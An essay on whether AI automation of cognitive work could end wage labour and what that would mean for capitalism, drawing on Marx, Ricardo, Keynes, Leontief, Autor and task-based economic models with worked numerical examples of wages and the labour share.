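# Could AI end wage labour, and what would that mean for capitalism?

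## Wage labour, capitalism and the labour share

Wage labour is work done for an employer in exchange for pay. Most adults in a capitalist economy live by it. Firms own the offices, machines and software, and people who own little such property sell firms their time. Artificial intelligence (AI) now performs a growing part of cognitive labour, which is paid work that mainly involves handling information, such as programming, analysis, writing and design. If AI can do the work people do for pay, capitalism might lose its workers, and perhaps also its profits or customers, or it might lose none of these.

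In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, the economist Branko Milanovic gives two reasons why an economy run entirely by machines could not stay capitalist. In Marxist theory, profit comes from surplus value, the value workers add beyond the value of their wages, so an economy with almost no workers would have almost no profit. In neoclassical economics, the mainstream school that explains prices and incomes by supply and demand, the problem is that without wages it is unclear who would buy what the machines make. Milanovic thinks that a growing sector of human services, or very large transfers to people who do not work, could prevent both problems. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) instead expect profits to survive full automation and owners' share of income to rise towards 100%. Without heavy taxes on capital, they expect almost everything to end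 up with the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or their heirs. The disagreement is partly about how economies work and partly about what the words mean.

### The wage relation

In the wage relation, people without productive property sell their capacity to work to owners for a wage. Karl Marx gave the classic description in *Capital Volume One* (1867). On his account, the worker sells labour power, the sum of a person's "mental and physical capabilities", and puts it at the employer's disposal for a time, rather than selling a finished product or the work itself. A company that hires a programmer for a year buys the use of her abilities and decides later what she will write. How much it gets from the purchase depends on tools, hours and management.

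Marx set two conditions for the sale of labour power. First, workers must own their labour power and sell it only for a limited period, since a person who sold all of it for good would be a slave. Second, they must have nothing else to sell. A bootmaker, for example, needs leather and enough to live on until the boots sell, and someone with neither has to sell the ability to make boots instead. Marx called such workers free in a double sense, because they are free to sell their own labour power and free of any property that would let them use it to work for themselves. They are legally free, but their lack of property compels them to sell their labour power, even though no particular employer forces them to.

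In *The Principles of Communism* (1847), Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels compared the security of wage workers with that of slaves and serfs. A slave's owner has an interest in keeping the slave alive, and a serf holds a piece of land and keeps part of what it yields. Wage workers have to sell themselves again every day, and they have an income only while somebody needs their labour. Engels did not think slavery preferable, and he placed the wage worker on a higher social level. But his comparison shows how automation would threaten wage workers, whose claim on output depends on an employer's need for labour.

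Self-employed people are outside the wage relation because they own what they work with. A plumber with a van and tools sells repairs, and a farmer with land sells crops. Marx separated peasant proprietors from wage workers on this ground in *Capital, vol. I*. Landlords and shareholders are also outside it, since they receive income from what they own whether or not they work. *Capital, vol. III* sorts modern society into three classes, whose incomes come from wages, profit and ground rent. Marx conceded there that intermediate groups blurred the lines even in England, and the manuscript breaks off a few paragraphs after he asks what makes a class.

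The division between workers and owners of capital is less clear today, since a nurse may own shares through a pension fund. But Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans held no stocks in 2022, and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. For most people who do own shares, the shares supplement a wage but could not replace it.

### Two definitions of capitalism

Whether an economy could lose wage labour and still be capitalist depends partly on how capitalism is defined. A common definition is private ownership of productive assets, markets, and production for profit. *What Is Capitalism?*, an International Monetary Fund explainer by Jahan and Mahmud, calls the profit motive the essential feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) traces a related view to the economists Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, who held that private property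 and free markets are the two necessary conditions. These accounts include a labour market, and Jahan and Mahmud mention that firms buy labour for money wages, but the accounts don't specify how many people must live by selling their labour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among capitalism's features that people own their labour power and are legally free to sell or withhold it. People could keep that legal freedom long after firms had stopped buying labour.

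A stricter definition also requires wage labour. According to the Stanford entry, Marx held that capitalism exists only where wage labour is widespread and workers have no alternative to it. Some non-Marxists agree that wage labour must be widespread. In *Conceptualizing Capitalism* (2015), the institutional economist Geoffrey Hodgson argues that if private property and markets were enough, capitalism would be up to five thousand years old, and the word would no longer distinguish the system under which output per person began to rise rapidly around 1800. His definition has four elements: private property, widespread markets, widespread employment contracts, and developed financial institutions that create credit money and trade debt.

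Hodgson thinks eighteenth-century financial institutions were decisive in the take-off. He does not think wage labour caused it, because rural day labour was already common in England after serfdom declined in the fourteenth century. He still includes employment contracts in his definition of capitalism, and accepts that capitalism would end if they disappeared. His example is a market economy of worker-owned cooperatives, where working owners replace employees.

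The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* describes a similar case, a society of independent producers who own their means of production and sell in markets, with no division into capitalists and workers. That society can count as capitalist under the property-and-markets definition but not under the stricter one. The same would be true of an economy of robots and shareholders. Hodgson points out that a definition distinguishes one kind of system from another, and that the analysis of how the system works comes afterwards. Choosing between these two definitions therefore will not show whether a workerless economy could make a profit or how its people would support themselves.

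### The labour share, the marginal product and the elasticity of substitution

The labour share is the fraction of national or business income that workers receive as wages and benefits. If an economy produces 100 and pays its workers 60, its labour share is 60%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* explains that the official American figure is labour compensation divided by output. Self-employed people's income mixes pay for work with a return on their own capital, so the Bureau assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees. The paper also warns that the measure does not show inequality among workers, because a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wage both count as labour income. The level depends on how the share is measured. For the second quarter of 2026, the Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* puts employee compensation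 at 50.4% of gross domestic income and the Bureau's business series at 53%.

Neoclassical economists explain the wage by labour's marginal product, the extra output that one more worker or one more hour adds when everything else stays the same. If nine bakers make 180 loaves a day and a tenth raises the total to 195, the tenth baker's marginal product is 15 loaves. The owner gains by hiring the tenth baker at any wage worth less than 15 loaves, and competition among employers pushes the wage up towards that amount. An employer with few rivals can pay less. Marx's account started instead from the cost of keeping workers and their families at the standard of living customary in their country.

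The bakery example also connects the wage to the labour share. If all ten bakers earn 15 loaves, they receive 150 of the 195, or about 77%, and the owner keeps the rest. In this account, the labour share is therefore the marginal product (15 loaves) divided by the average product (19.5 loaves). A technology that raises both will raise the wage, but it will also lower the labour share if it raises the average product by a larger percentage.

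More capital normally raises labour's marginal product. In Trammell and Patel's example, a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, but a pair of hands becomes more valuable when hammers are plentiful. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms replace one input with another. John Hicks (1932) and Joan Robinson (1933) introduced the concept independently, according to the HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5, and if they use 20% more, it is 2.

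De La Grandville and Solow (2016), in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*, state the standard result that the faster-growing input's share of income rises if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is above one, and falls if it is below one. The ratio of capital income to labour income changes by roughly (1 − 1/σ) times the percentage change in machines per worker. Suppose machines per worker grow by 10%. With an elasticity of 2, the return on each machine falls by about 5% relative to the wage, so the owners' income grows by about 5% relative to the workers'. With an elasticity of 0.5, the relative return falls by about 20%, so the owners' income shrinks by about 10% relative to the workers', even though they own more machines.

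Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour lie well below one, as Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, which would mean that accumulating capital has tended to raise labour's share of income. Those estimates describe the capital firms have used so far. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models AI as a separate form of capital, cautions that the estimates it draws on do not measure how easily AI can replace workers. Trammell and Patel accept the low historical figures but argue that sufficiently advanced AI and robotics will push the elasticity above one. The past estimates neither refute nor support this prediction, because they do not cover such technology.

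### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Talk of AI "ending work" can mean at least four things: that wages fall in some jobs, that average wages fall, that the labour share falls towards zero, or that paid employment ends.

Wages can fall in some jobs while most workers gain. If software halves what clients will pay for a translation, translators lose, and the clients have money left to spend on other people's work. The claim that average wages will fall is much stronger, because it requires the losses to outweigh the gains across the whole workforce. Average wages could fall even if everyone had a job.

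The labour share can fall a long way without average wages falling. Suppose an economy has output of 100 and total wages of 60, and automation raises output to 300 and total wages to 90. The labour share drops from 60% to 30%, but if prices and the number of workers stay the same, the average worker is 50% better off. Owners' income rises from 40 to 210. If output instead rose to 10,000 and total wages to 120, the labour share would be 1.2% and the average worker would earn twice the original wage.

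*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) argues from data on twelve countries that the labour share can fall while average wages rise. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds the same combination in a model where firms invest in both AI and ordinary capital. In that model, the labour share falls once the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds 1, but better AI lowers wages only when the elasticity exceeds about 3. Between those values, wages rise even though the labour share falls. The exact thresholds depend on Yango's assumptions, but the gap between them shows why a falling labour share is not enough evidence to conclude that wages are falling.

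Paid employment ends only if firms stop buying labour power or people stop selling it. Firms might stop because machines do everything for less than a person could live on. People might stop because dividends or public payments already cover their living costs. The consequences for workers would be very different in each case. Low wages would not end paid employment, because workers whose pay has collapsed and who own nothing else still depend on selling their labour power.

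### Why cognitive labour matters

Earlier waves of mechanisation removed huge numbers of jobs without ending wage labour, largely because displaced workers, or their children, found other kinds of labour power to sell. In Engels's description of the factory system, the division of labour broke a craft into simple, repeated motions that a machine could then perform better than a person. Keeping accounts, designing products, teaching and running the firm were harder to break down this way. As farms and later factories needed fewer workers, offices, schools and laboratories hired more. In Marx's terms, machines had replaced many of the physical capabilities that make up labour power, but workers could still sell the mental ones.

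AI competes with people for mental work. Milanovic names software development, writing and even mathematics among the skills that machines may make redundant. He expects displaced workers to move into nursing and other care, sport, skilled cooking, and teaching that is better than a machine's. Some of this work is physical, and some is valuable because a human being does it. For wage labour to survive on that basis, these jobs would have to employ roughly as many people as offices do now, at wages they can live on.

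## Two centuries of argument about machines and employment

Economists have disagreed for two hundred years about whether workers who lose their jobs to machines find other work. The English economist David Ricardo long believed that machines benefit landlords, capitalists and workers alike, apart from the trouble of moving from one trade to another. In 1821 he withdrew this opinion as far as workers were concerned, in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He now argued that a new machine could put most of an employer's workers out of work while leaving the employer no worse off.

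### Ricardo's machine

Ricardo's capitalist has £20,000 and produces food and other necessities. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this, a profit of 10% on the whole capital, and uses the remaining £13,000 to hire the same workers again.

One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine. The wage bill is still £13,000, but the workers now produce a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessities. The capitalist consumes the usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages. If pay per worker stays the same, nearly six in ten workers lose their jobs.

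| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Wages for the year | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced in the year | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist still owns £20,000 and still makes £2,000. With the machine, the smaller workforce needs to produce only £7,500 worth of goods a year, enough to replace its own wages and pay the profit. The capitalist may even gain, because machines make goods cheaper and the same £2,000 buys more. Ricardo wrote that he had wrongly assumed that a country's net income, from which owners live, and its gross income, which supports workers, always rise together.

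Ricardo's example depends on its assumptions. Freni and Salvadori, in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reconstruct it with modern production theory and find two cases in which it holds. In one, the machine makes a good that the rest of the economy does not need as an input. In the other, farmers use the machine without changing how they work the poorest land in cultivation.

Ricardo himself did not want to discourage machinery. He expected capitalists to save part of the money that cheaper goods left them and use it to hire more workers. He also thought that, in practice, inventions arrive gradually and are mostly paid for out of new savings. He argued that a country that kept machines out would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of the country's workers, while capital that stayed at home would always employ some, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men".

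Employment in Britain did grow over the following decades, but wages lagged behind output. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. After 1840, wages grew faster than output per worker.

### Compensation and the reserve army

Compensation theory is the view that machines create enough new work to make up for the work they destroy. Cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things, and the firms that make those things need workers. Owners invest their extra profits. Engineers and mechanics have to build the machines, and inventions open up new industries.

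Marx attacked a strong version of the theory, which he attributed to James Mill, John Stuart Mill and others. They held that a machine necessarily frees enough capital to employ the very workers it displaces. Marx imagined a carpet factory that spends £3,000 a year on materials and £3,000 on wages for 100 workers. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 saved in wages on a machine. This frees no capital, because all the money saved has gone into the machine. If the machine had cost £1,000, the remaining £500 would have employed about 16 of the 50, or fewer once the owner had bought materials for them to work on.

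Marx also thought that building the machine would not create enough work to replace the lost jobs. Its price covers the machine-maker's materials and profit as well as wages, and the carpet factory will not need a new machine until the first wears out. The dismissed workers also stop buying food and clothes, so workers in those trades may lose their jobs too.

But the carpet example leaves out what the owner saves after the first year. A £1,500 machine that lasts ten years costs about £150 a year in wear, while the dismissed workers cost £1,500 every year. The savings go into lower prices or higher profits, which leave somebody with more money to spend or invest. Marx accepted that new capital could employ displaced workers, but he objected that nothing guarantees this, that it takes time, and that the new jobs may go to other people.

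Marx also accepted that machines could increase employment in other industries. Machine spinning made yarn so cheap that hand-loom weavers at first had more work and higher earnings. People entered the trade until there were 800,000 weavers, and then the power loom ruined them. Marx thought new industries were too small to matter much. In the 1861 census for England and Wales, he counted 94,145 people working in gas, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and railways combined. He also counted 1,208,648 servants, slightly more than the number of people working in all the textile factories and mines combined.

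Marx's larger claim in *Capital* concerns the industrial reserve army, the unemployed and underemployed people whom employers can hire when business expands. As firms mechanise, wages take up a smaller part of their capital, so demand for labour still grows, but far more slowly than capital. If that part falls from 50% to 20% while total capital triples from £6,000 to £18,000, spending on wages rises only from £3,000 to £3,600. The reserve army holds wages down in slack times and limits their rise in booms. Marx wrote that when English farm wages rose in the 1850s, farmers brought in more machinery and soon had workers to spare again.

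Marx's theory explains how machines could keep wages low and workers dependent, but it does not predict the end of wage labour, since employers hire from the reserve of unemployed workers whenever they expand. Marx was right that British unemployment would keep rising and falling with the business cycle. His theory was a poor predictor of pay, because real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900 by Allen's figures.

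### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Great Depression began. He meant unemployment caused by people finding ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes thought the problem would be temporary. He predicted that in a hundred years living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high, and people could share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

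The economist Kaushik Basu, writing for Project Syndicate, calls Keynes's prediction "far off the mark", which is fair for working hours but not for economic growth. Output per person in Britain and the United States is now four to six times its 1930 level, yet full-time employees in both countries commonly work 35 to 40 hours a week or more. Keynes had divided human needs into absolute ones, which people can satisfy, and relative ones, which come from wanting to be better off than others and may have no limit. He expected people to turn to other pursuits once they had satisfied their absolute needs, but most kept working full time and bought more.

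Keynes also said little about ownership. A fifteen-hour week supports a family only if hourly pay rises along with output per hour and employers offer jobs with those hours. He did not explain how people without property would get either the higher pay or the shorter jobs.

### The automation debate of the 1960s

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum whose signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. They used the word "cybernation" for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. They argued that such systems could produce almost without limit and with little human labour, so jobs could no longer serve as the main way of distributing income. They asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

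They noted that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year since 1961, while official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. Including people who had given up looking, they estimated that over 8 million Americans wanted work, twice the official number of unemployed. By their count, private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957–62 on its own, and they did not expect it to create a significant number in the coming years.

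*Beyond Automation* (1964), from the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, argued that people depend on employment for their incomes while rising productivity depends on eliminating human labour, and that capitalism cannot resolve this conflict.

That August, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to study the subject. Its members included union leaders, the economist Robert Solow and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr., who took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission rejected the idea that productivity was about to make paid work obsolete. It concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand for goods and services.

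The Commission reasoned that if workers produce 3% more per hour and output stays the same, employers need about 3% fewer hours of work. Unemployment therefore falls only if output grows faster than productivity and the labour force combined, allowing for any fall in working hours. The Commission expected the labour force to grow by about 1.9% a year and productivity by 2.8%, so output would have to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. From 1953 to 1960 it had grown by only 2.4% a year. After 1960, growth of just over 4.5% a year brought unemployment down from 5.6% to 4.1%.

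This recovery is good evidence against the 1964 memorandum. Tax cuts and then spending on the Vietnam War raised demand, and employers hired people whom machines had supposedly made unemployable. In 1965 unemployment fell most among the least educated, from 7.6% to 5.9% for workers with eight years of schooling or less. When the Commission reported in February 1966, the overall rate was 3.8%, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014).

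The Commission's forecast was only partly right. It projected 88.7 million jobs in 1975, assuming 3% unemployment. Actual employment was close, at about 86 million, but unemployment averaged 8.5% after the oil shock and a deep recession. The Commission had never claimed that displacement was painless. Farm employment fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many who left, especially Black workers facing discrimination, were still poor when they moved to the cities. The Commission too recommended an income floor, along with public jobs for people whom private employers would not hire.

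### Leontief's horses

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief revived the argument when computers reached offices. In 1982 he wrote that machines had replaced human muscle and were now taking over increasingly complex mental tasks, so past experience was no longer a reliable guide (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he compared workers with farm horses, whose role in agriculture shrank until tractors had replaced them all.

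Ricardo had also used horses as an example, but his horses replaced workers. A farmer in his chapter dismisses fifty men and feeds horses with what the men used to eat, though the men might still find work in factories or as servants. Leontief's horses had no other work to move to because they had little to offer except muscle. Once engines supplied it more cheaply, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Leontief thought workers had no better guarantee of finding another use for their abilities.

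The horses also show why rising productivity need not protect workers. Leontief had already used them in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) to criticise output per worker as a measure. If the harvest stays the same while tractors replace horses, output per horse rises every year, even though each horse becomes less useful. In the terms of the bakery example, the average product rises while the marginal product falls, and the wage depends on the marginal product.

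So far, machines have not displaced people from work as they displaced horses. The number of Americans in work rose from about 101 million in 1983 to more than 160 million in 2024, and many of the new jobs were in offices. Leontief wrote that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows "specific instructions" (quoted on the blog Fabius Maximus, 2015). Much office work turned out to involve more than following such instructions, which partly explains why people have not been displaced.

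### Why there were still so many jobs

The labour economist David Autor developed this point in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Most jobs combine several tasks, and automating some of them can make the others more valuable. Between 1995 and 2010, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000. The number of bank tellers still grew slightly between 1980 and 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent more of their time selling services and dealing with customers.

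Autor argued that workers in an automated trade gain if they do the tasks that machines can't do, and if newcomers can't easily learn those tasks and push wages back down. The outcome also depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. Cheap food did not make people eat many times more, so agriculture's share of American employment fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000. People spent the savings on other goods and services, and workers moved into the industries that supplied those.

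Autor argued that computers could not do some tasks because people know more than they can tell, a difficulty he named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Programmers could write rules for bookkeeping, but nobody could write down all the rules for making a persuasive argument or cleaning an unfamiliar room. Computers therefore replaced people mainly in clerical and production jobs, in the middle of the pay scale, while employment grew in professional work and low-paid services. Autor recognised that machine learning might get round the difficulty by inferring rules from examples, but he doubted that it would soon replace most skilled workers.

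In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the economic historian Aaron Benanav agrees with automation theorists that demand for labour has been weak for decades, but denies that machines are the main cause. If they were, output per worker should have grown unusually fast. Instead, productivity growth in rich countries slowed after the early 1970s, and output growth slowed even more. By the Commission's arithmetic, that is enough to weaken hiring even if technology does not advance unusually fast.

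Benanav traces the slowdown to manufacturing. As more countries built similar industries, world markets filled with competing goods, which held down prices, profits and investment. Factories employed a shrinking share of workers, and no other sector replaced manufacturing as a source of rapid growth. Few people can afford to stay unemployed, so the result was mostly insecure and badly paid work, especially in services. His argument is therefore consistent with American unemployment falling below 4% in 2019.

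Automation can displace workers even when productivity grows slowly. A self-checkout that costs almost as much as a cashier, for example, replaces the cashier but adds little to output. But the slowdown seriously weakens the claim that rapid advances in machines caused decades of weak labour demand. It is a much poorer guide to what AI will do, since Benanav's evidence predates the systems that now perform cognitive work.

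### When the machines do cognitive work

The historical record is strong evidence against the idea that saving labour must by itself cause permanent mass unemployment. It also gives reason to distrust claims that machines have finally mastered mental work, since the 1964 signatories and Leontief both made that claim too early. But the move into new work was often slow and harsh for displaced workers, and a weaver ruined at fifty gained nothing from railway jobs created a generation later.

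But in every recorded case, machines could do only some of the tasks people did. Compensation theory depends on the remaining tasks. Cheaper goods and higher profits always create demand for something, but they create demand for labour only if people can produce part of it better or more cheaply than machines. Ricardo assumed they could when he wrote that machines need men to build and work them.

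AI weakens the two protections that earlier cognitive workers had. It can do much of the work for which nobody could write explicit rules, and a system that learns one kind of office work can often learn others, including work that displaced employees might have moved into. Two centuries without permanent mass unemployment therefore give good grounds for expecting workers to adjust to another partial automation, but much weaker grounds if machines can also do most of the new tasks. The Commission's test would still help distinguish these cases. In the 1960s, faster growth put displaced people back to work. If output were growing quickly and employers still did not want displaced workers, weak demand could not be the explanation.

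## How automating some tasks changes wages and the labour share

When machines take over part of the work, wages depend largely on what happens to the tasks that people keep. Economists study this with the task model, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give the example of a shirt, which takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. In the task model, a welding robot leaves human welders as good at welding as before, but firms no longer need them to do it. Older models instead treated new technology as something that made workers or machines better at everything they already did.

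Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, built a theory of growth on the idea that labour-saving machines require capital, so a firm buys one only if it costs less than the wages it saves. The same machine can therefore be profitable in a rich country but not in a poor one, which helps explain why productivity differs so much between countries. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, later explained that the model implies lower demand for labour in the tasks that machines take over, but higher demand in the remaining tasks, because each worker there is combined with more capital. The resulting higher wage makes further machines worth buying. Labour's share of income eventually falls to zero in the original model, which they considered a shortcoming because the historical share had stayed fairly close to two-thirds.

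### A worked example

Suppose production consists of many equally important tasks, and machines do a fraction b of them. One unit of capital does as much in an automated task as one unit of labour does in a manual one. Firms divide their capital K evenly among the automated tasks, so each gets K/b, and divide L workers evenly among the rest, so each gets L/(1 − b). In the simplest version, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, every task receives the same share of total spending whatever it costs. Output is then:

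Y = (K/b)^b × (L/(1 − b))^(1 − b)

Workers do a fraction 1 − b of the tasks, so they receive that fraction of income, and the wage is (1 − b)Y/L. Because the elasticity of substitution is exactly one here, only automation changes the labour share, and adding capital does not affect it.

The table shows what happens to one worker (L = 1) when the automated fraction rises from 40% to 60%, in an economy with little capital and in one with ten times as much.

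| | 40% of tasks automated | 60% of tasks automated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 40% | −33% |
| Output with K = 4 | 3.41 | 4.50 | +32% |
| Wage with K = 4 | 2.05 | 1.80 | −12% |
| Output with K = 40 | 8.57 | 17.93 | +109% |
| Wage with K = 40 | 5.14 | 7.17 | +39% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the fall in the labour share the displacement effect, and it is the same size in both economies. The economies differ in the productivity effect, which is the extra output that automation makes possible and the demand for labour that comes with it. For wages to rise when the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, output has to rise by more than 50%, which happens only if capital exceeds about 7.6 units per worker.

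More capital helps because it makes machines cheap relative to people. Before the change, hiring a worker costs 6 times as much as renting a machine to do the same work when K = 4, and 60 times as much when K = 40. Moving a task to machines therefore saves far more when K = 40. When K = 4, the same few machines have to cover more tasks as automation spreads, and by the time 60% of tasks are automated, a worker costs less than three times as much as a machine.

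The fall in wages need not last. With K = 4, automation almost doubles the return on each unit of capital, which gives owners a reason to invest. Once capital has grown by about a quarter, to just under 5, the wage returns to 2.05, though the labour share stays at 40%. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, likewise find that automation may reduce wages when capital is fixed, and then study an economy in which it can grow. How long the recovery takes depends on how quickly firms can build machines, which for AI means data centres and power stations as well as software.

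### So-so automation

The productivity effect depends on how much money a machine saves. In the same economy, with 40% of tasks automated, automating another 1% of all tasks lowers the labour share from 60% to 59%, which by itself would cut the wage by 1.7%. Output rises by roughly 0.01 × ln(cost of the worker / cost of the machine), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the machine is only 10% cheaper than the worker, output rises by about 0.1% and the wage falls by about 1.6%. If the machine costs a tenth as much as the worker, output rises by 2.3% and the wage rises by about 0.6%. Wages break even when the machine costs a little under a fifth as much as the worker.

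Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies that save little money "so-so technologies", and argue that they threaten wages more than technologies that save a lot. Their example in 2019 was automated customer service, which had replaced staff while giving callers worse help. A self-checkout that costs almost as much as a cashier is also so-so, even if it works perfectly.

The same machine can be good for labour where workers are scarce and bad for it where they are plentiful, because scarce workers earn higher wages and replacing them saves more. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this as one reason automation appears to have been better for labour demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are short of middle-aged production workers, than in the United States. Improving machines that already do a task, for example by replacing a robot with a faster one, displaces nobody, and the extra output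 raises demand for workers who do other tasks.

### New tasks for people

If automation were the only kind of technical change, people would be left with a shrinking list of old tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo add new tasks that people do better than machines, and call the resulting gain in labour's share the reinstatement effect. They number tasks from N − 1 to N, with the newest tasks numbered highest, and machines can do the tasks numbered up to I. Automation raises I, and new tasks raise N. In the Cobb-Douglas case the labour share is N − I, so a share of 60% stays at 60% as long as I and N rise at the same speed. New tasks also raise output, so in this model they always increase demand for labour.

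The mechanisation of American farming shows all these effects. As horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual work between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. Total demand for labour still grew, even though agriculture was then about a third of the economy. Production moved towards industry, which used more labour for each dollar of output, and industry's own labour share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890 as factories created new kinds of jobs. Between 1980 and 2015, about half of American employment growth came in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

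New tasks may not keep up with automation. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, whether they do depends on the price of labour relative to capital. Automation makes labour cheaper, so inventors gain less from replacing it and more from finding new uses for it, and the two kinds of invention can settle into balance. But if capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing every task.

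Nakamura and Zeira are more optimistic, and conclude that unemployment caused by automation will shrink towards zero. They reason that firms adopt new machines only while wages are high, and that wages stay high only if new tasks for people arrive faster than machines take over old ones. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumptions that firms adopt every new machine and that the labour share stays above some positive floor. They describe the second as an assumption about the future. Their model is useful for working out what must happen for labour to keep its share, but it gives no independent reason to think that labour will.

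### Higher wages, smaller share

In the worked example, automation raises the wage up to a point and then lowers it. The wage peaks at a labour share of about 58% when K = 4 and about 33% when K = 40. *Resolving the automation paradox* proves more generally that the wage-maximising labour share depends only on capital per hour of labour. The proof assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning doubling both capital and labour doubles output. If the labour share is above the wage-maximising level, automation can raise wages while reducing that share.

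The paper also estimates that the labour share is above this level in all twelve countries it covers. It attributes about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labour share. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021, which the paper estimates reduced wage growth by about 6%.

These estimates are much weaker than the proof. With an elasticity close to one, as the paper finds for the United States, the estimated effect on wages depends mainly on the logarithm of capital per hour, which changes with the unit of measurement. Capital of $200 per hour has a logarithm of 5.3, but the same capital counted in thousands of dollars has a logarithm of −1.6, which reverses the sign of the result. A real effect on wages could not depend on the choice of unit. The calculation needs a measure of how much capital it takes to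 replace an hour of work in a particular task, and national totals do not provide one. The argument also applies only when technology or capital accumulation causes the fall in the labour share. If the cause is instead that firms have gained power over their customers or workers, the paper's reasoning implies that wages fall with nothing to offset the loss.

Yango's model also produces higher wages and a lower labour share, but through a different mechanism. Firms combine physical capital, such as buildings and vehicles, with an input made up of labour and AI capital. Physical capital receives 33% of the income that goes to inputs, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is set at 2. Under these assumptions, a 10% increase in AI capital raises output by 1.38% and reduces the labour share by 1.03%, so wages rise by 0.35%.

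This combination occurs in Yango's model at elasticities between 1 and about 3 (see the opening section). The upper limit is 1 divided by physical capital's share (1/0.33), and it exists because the model holds physical capital and hours of work fixed. As AI grows, workers and AI together have to share the same buildings and vehicles, which holds down how much each worker adds to output. If firms could expand physical capital at an unchanged cost, more AI would raise the wage at any finite elasticity in this model. If AI investment draws money away from other capital, as it does at first in Yango's simulations, workers do worse.

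The elasticity of 2 is an assumption, since there are few direct estimates for AI. Yango calls it conservative because most estimates for capital in general are lower, but those estimates do not cover AI.

### Why saving alone could drive automation

So far, automation has depended on somebody inventing a machine for a new task. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, argue that ordinary saving and investment would drive it even without further inventions. A worker can learn new skills but has only one body to use them with, while someone who owns a machine can keep buying more and collect income from all of them.

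As people save, capital grows faster than the workforce, and machines become cheaper relative to wages. Firms then automate tasks that machines could already do but that people used to do more cheaply. Ray and Mookherjee suggest that a burger chain may still employ cooks because they cost less than a burger-making machine, rather than because nobody knows how to build one.

The process would stall if making robots always required people, because rising wages would then make robots more expensive too. The argument therefore depends on what Ray and Mookherjee call self-replication, which means that robots can produce more robots at a cost that does not keep rising with wages. In their numerical example, making one robot takes at least half a unit of work, however many other machines the factory has. If a robot can do only half a unit of work or less, a robot workforce cannot replace itself,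 firms never use robots, and labour keeps 50% of income. If a robot can do more than that, the price of robots has a ceiling, and labour's share falls towards zero as the economy grows.

Two further conditions are that some households are patient enough to keep saving, and that people keep dividing their spending among different goods in roughly the same proportions as they get richer. Workers can retrain for occupations that robots have not reached, but this only slows the fall in labour's share unless customers spend a growing part of their income on what those occupations produce.

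The result holds even if capital and labour are poor substitutes within each industry. The low elasticities of substitution that economists have measured in the past therefore do not refute it, although under the usual formula they would imply a rising labour share. A robot counts as capital in the accounts, but in production it acts as additional labour, which makes the ordinary machines around it more useful.

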